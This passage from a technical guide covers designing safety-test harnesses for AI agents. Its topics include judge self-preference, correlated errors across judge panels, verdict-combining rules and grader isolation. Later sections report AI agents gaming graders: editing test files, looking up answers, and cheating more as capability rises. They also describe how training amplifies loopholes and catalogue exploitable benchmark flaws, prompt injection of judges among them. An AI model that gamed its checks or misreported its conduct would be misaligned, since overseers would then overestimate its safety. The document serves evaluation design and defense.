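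Code could determine the correct verdict on two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. On LiveCodeBench, which had 5,685 tests for 177 problems, the judge had to decide whether a program would pass a particular test. The third, HealthBench, has 48,562 criteria for medical conversations, many of them matters of opinion. Its reference label was a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family.

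For each judge, Pombal and colleagues compared the false pass rate on criteria that the judge's own responses failed with the rate on criteria that responses from unrelated model families failed. If the ratio of the first rate to the second is above 1, the judge was more lenient with itself.

| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
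| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | LiveCodeBench | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | IFEval | 35.9% | 36.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HealthBench | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.7 |

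On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But its false pass rate was about 2% on other developers' programs and 38% on its own. Someone building a harness who tested GPT-5 only on other developers' programs would have greatly underestimated how often it passes its own incorrect programs.

Part of the gap comes from the programs themselves. A strong programmer's mistakes tend to be subtle, and all the judges had more trouble with the kind of program GPT-5 got wrong. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. These estimates are rough because they rest on 209 and 247 tests. Also, when two programs fail the same test,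 one mistake may be easier to spot than the other.

The results in the other rows are much less striking. GPT-5's figure on IFEval comes from 7 false passes in 32 failures, too few to establish a bias. Qwen 3 235B had a low false pass rate on code, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct, so it must have failed many programs that worked. On HealthBench, five of the twelve judges graded their own responses more harshly than those from unrelated models.

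Using a related model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failed solutions as those of unrelated models, and 1.62 times as likely to pass those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in the same family.

HealthBench's results also depend on the source of the reference labels. The panel of five that supplied them included gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which showed no self-preference when measured against that panel. When Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the reference without the vote from gpt-oss-120b's model family, its self-preference ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26. A harness author who scores a judge against labels from a related model will underestimate the judge's bias in the same way.

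### Length, familiarity, recognition and shared beliefs

A judge doesn't need anything like vanity to favour its own model. Pombal and colleagues tested three simpler explanations by grouping the responses.

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose with length, from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs to 5.3 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. The trend was slight on HealthBench and absent on IFEval.

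Familiarity explained less than Wataoka's theory would suggest. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was still 1.5 among the most predictable quarter of responses, although self-preference should disappear among equally predictable responses if judges simply prefer predictable text. Familiarity mattered more in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues. Judges gave each word or word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave those in an unrelated model's answer, and accounting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%. This is a statistical association, and an answer may be predictable to a judge partly because it is good.

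Recognition was the factor most clearly linked to leniency. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.9 for the programs a judge recognised as its own and 0.7 for those it didn't. This doesn't show that recognition caused the leniency, because a judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if the program looks correct to it.

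In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to separate style from content by editing the answers being judged. Five judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer gave a choice and the reasoning behind it. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same replacements had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer, so the edits hadn't simply made the answer worse.

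The researchers then removed the difference in style altogether by having the judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With both answers in the same style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own.

This shared belief matters most for safety grading. If the mail agent treats long-standing suppliers as permitted recipients of "internal" documents, it will send them one, and a copy of the same model will probably judge that acceptable when it reads the log. Rewording the log will not correct this.

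### Judges related through training data

A judge with a different name from a different company may still be related to the tested system, because many developers train models partly on text that another model wrote. Suppose a start-up builds its mail agent by training an open model on 100,000 replies from a large commercial model, then uses the commercial model as an outside judge. The agent has learned the judge's style, and possibly its standard for what counts as confidential.

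In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour student models trained on data written by the judge or a related model. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data: they are the same model, one inherited from the other, or both belong to the same family. Judges favoured the related students on several benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that this bias is harder to detect than those already known.

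A judge and the system it tests can be related through shared training data, which can't be detected by comparing their names or checking whether the judge wrote the output. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most current models are related in this way to some degree, and consider how to measure it an open question. The "unrelated" models in their comparison group may therefore have been related to the judge too, which would make a judge's leniency towards its own family look smaller than it is.

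A harness author should ask the developer which model the system runs on and which models produced its training data. If the developer won't say, the author has no basis for calling any model-based judge independent and should rely more on fixed code.

### When the judge is told who wrote the output

Two of the studies seem to disagree about labels. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 questions with each answer's author named, judges favoured themselves slightly less, by 0.09 places out of 1.24. Chae and colleagues found that labels alone could change a judge's scores.

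Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as an event or a setting, from a fixed list of 200. The models wrote no text, so judges couldn't recognize a set by its writing style. Judges then scored each set from 1 to 7. After a correction for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, eight of the judges showed no overall self-preference. The other two barely distinguished between the sets, putting at least 81% of their ratings for each criterion on two adjacent scores. The researchers then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The same sets scored 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second. Six judges both raised their scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered them for sets labeled as another model's.

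Differences in design could account for the disagreement. In the medical study, the judge could already pick up clues to authorship from eight full answers, so a name added little, whereas in the story experiment the label was the only clue. The labels also differed, since a judge shown "your own" doesn't have to work out authorship from a product name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra". Finally, Ansari and colleagues asked for eight answers to be ranked side by side, while Chae and colleagues asked for one set to be scored at a time, which leaves more room for a small shift. Nobody has yet varied these features within one experiment, so this explanation is provisional.

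The effect is also small, which fits what Khullar and colleagues found when they named the author in a fresh conversation. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points out of ten and lowered the feasibility score.

A harness should leave out of the judge's prompt any mention of who produced the run. "Review the run you just completed" could make the judge lenient, while "Review this run by another AI" could make it harsh, which would distort the false alarm rate.

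### What the remedies achieve

Removing names is easy and worth doing, but most of the problem remains. In the medical study, the bias was no smaller when the judges saw no names.

Rewording has a larger effect but is riskier. Mahbub and Feng also restyled programs without changing what the programs did, and judges then became better at rejecting their own faulty code. But a tool that rewords a transcript could remove the evidence. If it changes "attached: Q3 price list (internal)" to "attached the requested document", no judge can find the leak. Rewording also can't remove shared beliefs, and using the judge to do the rewording made matters worse.

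Detailed criteria only partly reduce self-preference. The medical study's judges favoured themselves by 1.26 places without the five scoring criteria, about the same as with them, and Pombal and colleagues found bias even where the criteria were fully objective. But judges showed much less self-preference when they graded criteria than when they compared two answers directly, which is a good reason to ask for a pass or fail. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, report that having judges compare answers on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, which is useful but leaves more than two thirds of the bias.

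The evidence on whether reasoning makes judges less biased is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers if they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and found that reasoning helped some judges, while Qwen models often became more biased. In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on IFEval rose from about 1.0 at its default setting to about 1.6 at every specified level of reasoning, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. More reasoning can therefore make a judge both more accurate and more biased, if its errors on other models' outputs fall faster than its errors on its own.

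Choosing a judge from another family gives the most independence, because it removes the lift that Awuni and colleagues measured. But that lift was only 3.4 to 8.4 points, and judges can differ in competence by far more. On IFEval, GPT-5 passed 21.9% of its own failures, while Gemma 3 27B passed 87.6% of the failures of models unrelated to it. A company that replaced GPT-5 with Gemma to grade GPT-5's instruction-following would gain independence but probably lose most of its ability to detect failures. The outside verifier in Sion and April's coding study was also weak at detecting failures, though less so.

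### How far this applies to safety verdicts

None of these experiments compared judges from the same family with judges from other families on whether an agent had broken a safety rule. The closest evidence comes from HealthBench, where some criteria describe bad behaviour, so the judge has to report that something undesirable happened, as a safety grader does. Pombal and colleagues found that such criteria slightly increased self-preference, raising the odds of an undeserved favourable verdict on the judge's own response by a further 8%. Criteria about emergency referrals, such as whether the assistant should have sent someone to hospital, roughly doubled those odds. The uncertainty range for that estimate is 1.2 to almost 4 times, and a vote of other models determined which verdicts counted as correct, so the result is more a reason for caution than a measurement of leniency on safety.

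The finding most likely to carry over is that a model and its judge can share a misunderstanding, because this doesn't depend on style or on the judge recognising anything. Huyut's simulated bank gives an example involving rules, in which the reviewing copy of the model didn't help with deadlines that the first copy had miscounted.

Style should influence the judge less when it reads a server log, which contains little of the agent's prose. The story experiment supports this, since the models wrote no text there and showed no overall self-preference. A judge that reads the agent's full transcript, including its explanations and excuses, is in much the same position as the judges in these studies.

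The size of the bias doesn't carry over at all. Within a single paper, the ratio ranged from 0.7 to 20 depending on the judge and the task. The mail company has to measure its own candidates, and it already has 50 labelled leaks by its own agent. It could add 50 leaks by an unrelated agent in the same scenarios, and give all 100 to both judges with the same evidence and the same prompt. The results might look like this (the numbers are imaginary):

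| Judge | Passed, of 50 leaks by the company's agent | Passed, of 50 leaks by the unrelated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the company's agent | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |
| Outside family | 8 (16%) | 9 (18%) |

The same-family judge passes three times as many leaks from the related model as from the unrelated one. The outside judge does about equally well on both sets, so the related model's leaks don't seem to be harder to spot in general. That points to a same-family bias. To choose a judge, however, the company needs only the first column of results and each judge's false alarm rate on safe runs. If the outside judge had passed 20 of the company's own leaks, the same-family judge would be the better grader despite its bias.

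## Combining several judges

The mail company could use both judges and fail every run that either of them fails. The same-family judge missed 15 of the 50 leaks and the outside judge missed 8, so between 0 and 8 leaks would get past both, depending on how much their misses overlap. Software engineers faced the same question about overlap in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs.

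### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The method is called N-version programming, and its promised benefit rests on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

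Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99.03% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. Programs from both universities shared faults.

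The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that in the same data, groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, even though the failures weren't independent. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs.

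### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain joint failures by the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. Two programs written separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

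P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of failing together if failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even programmers who share nothing will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same argument applies to judges. Suppose 90% of leaks are obvious and the rest are subtle, and each judge misses 5% of the obvious ones and 55% of the subtle ones. Each judge then misses 10% of leaks overall. Even if two judges err independently on any given leak, both will miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of leaks, over three times the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

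Eckhardt and Lee also showed that adding voters can eventually make a majority vote worse. In this example, a majority vote passes 6.4% of leaks with three judges, 6.0% with five, and 8.4% with 101. Most judges miss a subtle leak, so in a large panel they will usually outvote the ones that catch it.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied this to fault detection in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000). Repeating one technique brings diminishing returns, while adding a second can help more if it is strong where the first is weak.

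For the mail test, this is a reason to pair a judge with a very different kind of check, such as a script that compares the contents of each attachment with the files in the legal department's register. The script would detect a renamed price list, but it would miss confidential prices that the agent had typed into the body of a message, which a judge might catch.

### How many judges a panel is worth

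*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of language models overlap. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each dataset had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the majority label was taken as correct.

On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of judges converts this into the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information. If *k* judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. For *n* independent judges it is σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

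*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

No number of further judges with the same correlation could bring this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had had the same individual weaknesses but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On the two other language-inference datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel still gives some protection to a company that doesn't know which judge is best, since the average member was right on only about 67.5% of items in the main dataset.

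Agreement among all the judges was weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Choosing judges from different developers helped little, because each of the three most correlated pairs contained judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

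These figures may not transfer fully to safety verdicts. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Such readings can't explain all of the shared errors, because the effective number of judges was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. A safety judge also reads a log and a written policy rather than comparing two sentences, and its misses matter separately from its false alarms.

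*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses data closer to safety, 300 pairs of responses from the safety preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better response in each pair. Their errors correlated at 0.60, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.37 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 68.0% of pairs, while the average judge was right on 71%. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models produced a panel of eleven that was equivalent to 3.11 independent judges and was right on 71.3% of pairs.

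A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts, though. On a more general set of 400 pairs, the same eleven judges were equivalent to 3.83 independent judges and the panel of three to only 1.41, but the panel of three was right more often (93.3% versus 91.5%). Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

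The difference between votes and runs matters when a harness reports uncertainty. Ten judges who each grade the same 100 runs produce 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 runs. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, treating every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each item counted once.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) looked at misses alone, which is closer to what a safety test needs. Three small open models had to spot false claims made by changing a number or a name in a true claim. For changed numbers, their misses correlated at 0.40, and all three accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. For changed names, the correlation was 0.37, and all three accepted the same false claim 18 times as often. When the same models also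 saw a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim. The references were a best case, but the result suggests that the mail company should give its judges the legal department's register before it adds more judges.

### Misses with a common cause

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. In a test harness, a prompt that misstates the policy or a log that omits some attachments can be a common cause that misleads several judges, even if they come from unrelated developers.

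Suppose two graders miss violations with probabilities *a* and *b*, and their misses have correlation ρ. Then

P(both miss) = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*)).

If two graders each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, 1% of violations are missed by both. If their misses correlate at 0.39, about the level in the studies by Kohli and by Zhou and Lin, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 4.5%. The second grader therefore misses nearly half of the violations that the first one misses.

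Ghanem and Al-Bander use a simple model from reliability engineering to show what happens with more graders. With probability γ, a common cause makes every grader miss the violation. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *k* graders miss it is

γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ.

If each judge has a 10% miss rate and the correlation between their misses is 0.39, then γ, the chance that a shared cause makes every judge miss, is about 4.2%, and *q*, each judge's miss rate otherwise, is about 6.1%. Adding a third judge lowers the joint miss rate from 4.5% to 4.2%, and even a hundred judges would leave it at about 4.2%. Correcting a faulty prompt or an incomplete log reduces γ, so it can lower the joint miss rate more than adding any number of judges.

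### Majority vote or veto

A harness with several graders needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can follow the majority, fail a run if any grader fails it, or pass a run only if all graders pass it. The last two rules differ only when a grader returns no verdict. If one grader passes a run and the other crashes, the run passes under the any-fail rule because no grader failed it, but it doesn't pass under the all-pass rule. Since missing evidence should never produce a pass, a safety harness should require all graders to pass a run and record it as undecided if any of them returns no verdict.

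The table compares the rules for three graders that each miss 10% of violations and wrongly fail 2% of safe runs. The correlated columns use the common-cause model, with a correlation of 0.39 for both misses and false alarms.

| Rule | False pass rate, independent | False alarm rate, independent | False pass rate, correlated | False alarm rate, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
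| All must pass | 0.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Any pass is enough | 27.1% | under 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.8% |

Requiring every grader to pass a run nearly eliminates false passes when the graders are independent. When they are correlated, this rule allows only slightly fewer false passes than a majority vote and causes over five times as many false alarms. In the mail test, with 50 leaks and 450 safe runs, it would catch about half a leak more than a majority vote but raise 16 more false alarms.

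That comparison depends on the model, in which, if most graders miss a violation, all of them usually do. In practice, a lone dissenter may be right more often. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three judges that check claims against evidence. In almost half of the cases where the evidence conflicted but the panel still declared the claim true or false, one judge had noticed the conflict and been outvoted. When any judge could block a one-sided verdict, the panel recognised 89.3% of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 78.0% to 67.0%.

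Language models also tend to approve too much, and a majority vote can't correct a bias that most of the judges share. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that majority voting wasn't enough to remove this bias and that giving a minority of judges a veto worked better. A veto therefore makes sense when missing a violation would do much more harm than reviewing a safe run. A majority vote is better when false alarms cause serious problems and the judges don't share a bias toward approval. Either way, the company has to test the whole panel on labelled runs, because the judges' individual error rates don't determine how often they err together.

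### What a second required pass guarantees

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a result about combining a deterministic check, meaning fixed code that always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, with any other grader. The result holds however badly the other grader performs.

Suppose a run passes only if both the deterministic check *D* and another grader *J* pass it. On a fixed set of labelled runs, adding *J* to *D* can't raise the false pass rate, because every violating run that passes both also passes *D* alone, and the number of violating runs stays the same. Adding *J* can't lower the false alarm rate and may raise it, because every safe run that *D* fails still fails, and *J* may fail others.

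If a pass from either grader is enough, both results reverse. The combination still passes every violating run that *D* passes, plus any that only *J* passes, so the false pass rate can't fall. A safe run fails only if both graders fail it, so the false alarm rate can't rise.

The proof does not depend on the accuracy of *J* or the correlation between the graders, so it also covers an attacker who hides instructions to the judge in an email. The attacker may get the judge to pass the run, but a script that compares attachments with a register ignores the text and fails the run. The attacker could still get the judge to fail safe runs, which would waste the company's time. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their software to accept only the rule that requires both passes, so nobody can weaken the guarantee by changing a setting.

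However, the guarantee is only relative to *D*. If the script misses 60% of leaks, adding a judge ensures only that the combined check misses no more than 60%. If the company simplifies the script because it now also has a judge, it loses the guarantee.

Retries can also undo the benefit of combining judges. Some harnesses rerun a judge after it returns a fail and accept a pass from any attempt. A judge that misses 10% of violations would then pass 27.1% of them within three attempts, if its errors were independent across attempts. The same problem arises when an agent can keep revising its work until it passes a check. A harness that needs retries to handle crashes should repeat only the attempts that produced no verdict.

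### What the agent's own report may decide

Nothing in the proof stops the mail agent itself from being *J*. Suppose the company's script checks the server log for all 500 runs. It misses 5 of the 50 leaks because the agent had typed the confidential prices into the message, and it fails 4 safe runs. The agent's field misses 30 leaks and fails 9 safe runs, as before. Of the 5 leaks that the script missed, the agent admits one, and one of the safe runs fails both checks. (The overlap is imaginary, like the rest of the example.)

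| Rule | Leaks passed, of 50 | Safe runs failed, of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 5 (10%) | 4 (0.9%) |
| Agent's field alone | 30 (60%) | 9 (2%) |
| Both must pass | 4 (8%) | 12 (2.7%) |
| Either pass is enough | 31 (62%) | 1 (0.2%) |

Letting the agent's pass override the script would be worse than using the field alone, because it would also miss the one leak that the script missed and the agent admitted. Letting the agent's admission override the script's pass catches that leak but adds 8 false alarms. The rule that a self-report may fail a run but never pass one therefore holds here too. An admission can also send the run to a person for review.

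Review is usually better than automatic failure. Here, a person would have to read the 9 runs that the script passed and the agent failed, and would find one leak. If the reviewer judges the runs correctly, the company would avoid the 8 extra false alarms. If nobody has time to review these runs, the harness can leave them undecided, but that makes the published leak rate less precise.

Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how often the agent confesses falsely. The reading is a small burden if the leaked files could include a merger plan, but it may not be worthwhile if they contain only a restaurant's opening hours. If the agent admitted leaks in 20% of safe runs, the company would have to read about 90 safe runs to find the same single leak.

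Requiring every grader to pass a run is too strict when the script raises many false alarms. For example, the script might fail every run in which an attachment has "price" in its name, including price lists that the company publishes on its website. Neither the agent nor any additional judge could reverse those fails. The best remedy is to correct the script. If that isn't possible, the company could let an independent reviewer overturn the script's fails, but the guarantee would no longer hold, so the company would have to measure how often the reviewer wrongly clears a leak. The agent still shouldn't have that power, because it would be overruling the check on its own conduct.

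Requiring outside evidence for a pass can also be too strict when the question is what the agent intended. No outside record could supply that evidence, so every run would stay undecided. The company can publish the agent's answers as a separate, self-reported figure and use the log to decide the leak test.

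## Keeping the grader and its evidence out of the tested system's reach

The mail company now has a script that compares the server log with the legal department's register, and perhaps a judge whose pass counts only if the script also passes the run. If the company runs these on the agent's own machine, the agent could alter the grader's code, the evidence the grader reads or the file that holds the verdicts. Any of these changes could turn a fail into a pass. The error rates the company measured for its script would no longer apply, because they describe the script as its engineers wrote it.

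### What NIST found in its own evaluations

In late 2025 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an account of models cheating in its agent evaluations. NIST counts a run as cheating if the solution goes against what the evaluator intended, even if the model broke no stated rule. The definition doesn't consider whether the model knew the solution was unintended, because a score that comes from a loophole measures the wrong thing either way. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair to models that solve the task as intended.

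NIST looked for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information it wasn't supposed to have, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, it produces something that the automatic grader accepts even though it hasn't done the task. NIST's staff searched old logs with a tool built on language models and checked every successful case themselves. Among 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, they found five that o4-mini had passed without properly fixing the bug and two that o3 had passed by looking up a later version of the code.

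Failed attempts were much more common. Several models edited the test files used to grade them, but this never worked because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. Restoring the files works whether or not anyone detects the edits or knows why the model made them.

If a model games a test of hacking skill, its developers will overestimate how dangerous it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, but if it games a leak test, they will overestimate how safe it is.

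### How training and selection enlarge a loophole

A loophole that an agent stumbles on in one run out of a hundred barely affects a single evaluation. It matters much more if developers use the verdicts to train the next version, because reinforcement learning increases the frequency of whatever behavior earned a high reward.

Suppose honest runs pass a test 60% of the time and runs that use a loophole always pass. The developers keep the passing runs, train the next version to imitate them, and repeat. If each version reproduces the mix of runs in its training data, the odds that a run uses the loophole grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, each round. Starting from 1% of runs, the loophole appears in half of them after nine rounds and 96% after fifteen. The recorded pass rate climbs from 60% to 98%, although honest runs have not improved. In real training, honest runs usually improve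 too, which slows the loophole's spread. It spreads fastest on tests that an honest agent often fails.

Even without any training, selection can favor an agent that benefits from a fault in the grader. If the company tries twenty prompts for its agent and ships the one with the highest pass rate, a prompt that happens to trigger such a fault has a good chance of being chosen.

More capable models may also find more loopholes. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more.

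### The BenchJack audit

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much room ten popular agent benchmarks leave for cheating. Its tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent read a benchmark's source code and find where the grading software relies on something the tested agent controls. BenchJack then tries to build a fake agent that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The fake agent may use only the information and actions a real agent would have in an official run.

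BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes, all of which could also occur in the mail test:

| Class | What is wrong | The same flaw in the mail test |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | The script runs on the agent's machine |
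| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | The agent can read which requests are bait |
| Remote code execution | The grader may run the agent's output as code | The script executes part of the agent's record |
| Prompt injection | A judge may take the agent's text as instructions | The judge's prompt doesn't mark where the agent's words begin |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts superficial matches | The script compares only file names |
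| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader tests something easier than the task | A check that crashes counts as a pass |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a result the agent could have written | The script copies `policy_violation` |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need | The agent has administrator rights |

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much to trust its scores. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than several other kinds of flaw, but they tended to expose every task at once.

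The near-perfect scores show how much an agent could gain by cheating, but they don't measure how often agents cheat. BenchJack had the source code and an instruction to look for flaws, while NIST found only a handful of cases of successful cheating in ordinary runs. Zheng and colleagues report cheating in 69% of 456 runs, but this isn't a general rate either, because they selected those runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which researchers had provoked the cheating. The ten benchmarks also measure capability rather than safety. A safety harness with the same design would have the same weaknesses, but the audit doesn't show how common such harnesses are.

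Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Nearly all of the original attacks stopped working, but when BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share on those four from near 100% to under 10%, and on two to zero. Before the repairs, these benchmarks already had strong isolation, fixed scoring rules and strict parsing of the agent's output. In some of the others, the agent and the grader ran in the same process, and the paper calls such flaws "design choices to be undone". A share of zero means that BenchJack found no further attacks, but a different attacker might.

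### A separated design

The audit's authors also published a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. It covers isolation, the handling of the agent's output, judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing. Many of its items fit into a design with six steps, in the order in which a harness would carry them out:

1. **Record events outside the system's environment.** The mail server runs on a machine that the agent can reach only by sending and receiving mail, and it writes its own log. A proxy, a relay that all traffic to the model has to pass through, records what the model received and returned. This stops the agent from omitting or inventing events. The agent should also have no administrator rights and only the network access its task needs.
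2. **Freeze the evidence when the run ends.** The harness stops the agent and every program it started, then copies the log and the agent's files to storage the agent can't reach. This prevents a program that is still running from changing the evidence while the grader reads it. The harness should also keep the policy, the register and the grader's version, which a later auditor will need to reproduce the verdict.
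3. **Grade in a clean environment.** The grader starts on a fresh machine with its own code, its own settings and its own copy of the register. The harness copies in only the evidence it has frozen. Changes that the agent made to the test machine therefore can't affect how the grader works.
4. **Withhold the system's account of itself.** The grader sees which messages and files went out, but not the `policy_violation` field or the agent's explanation of what it did. This keeps the agent from talking the grader into an excuse.
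5. **Treat the system's text as data.** A leak can be in the body of a message, so the grader has to read some of the agent's words. The script never executes them and marks a run as undecided if its record doesn't fit the expected format. A judge's prompt marks clearly where the agent's text begins and ends, and the judge replies in a fixed format. These measures make it harder for the agent, or an outsider whose email it quotes, to give the grader orders.
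6. **Store the verdict where nobody can edit it.** The grader can add verdicts to the results log but can't change old ones, and the agent has no access at all. Anyone who wants to correct a verdict has to add a new entry with a reason. This prevents the agent, or an employee with a deadline, from quietly replacing a fail.

The fifth step is weaker for a language-model judge than for a script. A language model has no strict boundary between instructions and data, so clever text may still influence its verdict. This is one reason to also require a pass from a check written in fixed code.

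The second step is easy to neglect because nobody notices missing evidence until someone questions a verdict. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored stored agent traces on whether a reader could reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. Four inputs that looked alike scored between 0.46 and 0.83 out of 1. None of the traces held enough information to replay the decision under different conditions, such as a different policy. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates that identical results can rest on very different evidence.

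Separating the grader from the tested system leaves some problems unsolved. Zheng and colleagues worked out what each of six common isolation mechanisms would have prevented in the runs they had labelled. A separate grading environment would have removed most of the exposure on four of their seven criteria for an intact evaluation. None of the six mechanisms would have helped when a grader passed runs after an internal failure or when its criterion didn't capture the task. The company therefore still needs the undecided verdict, the dummy subjects, and people to look for what the grader missed.

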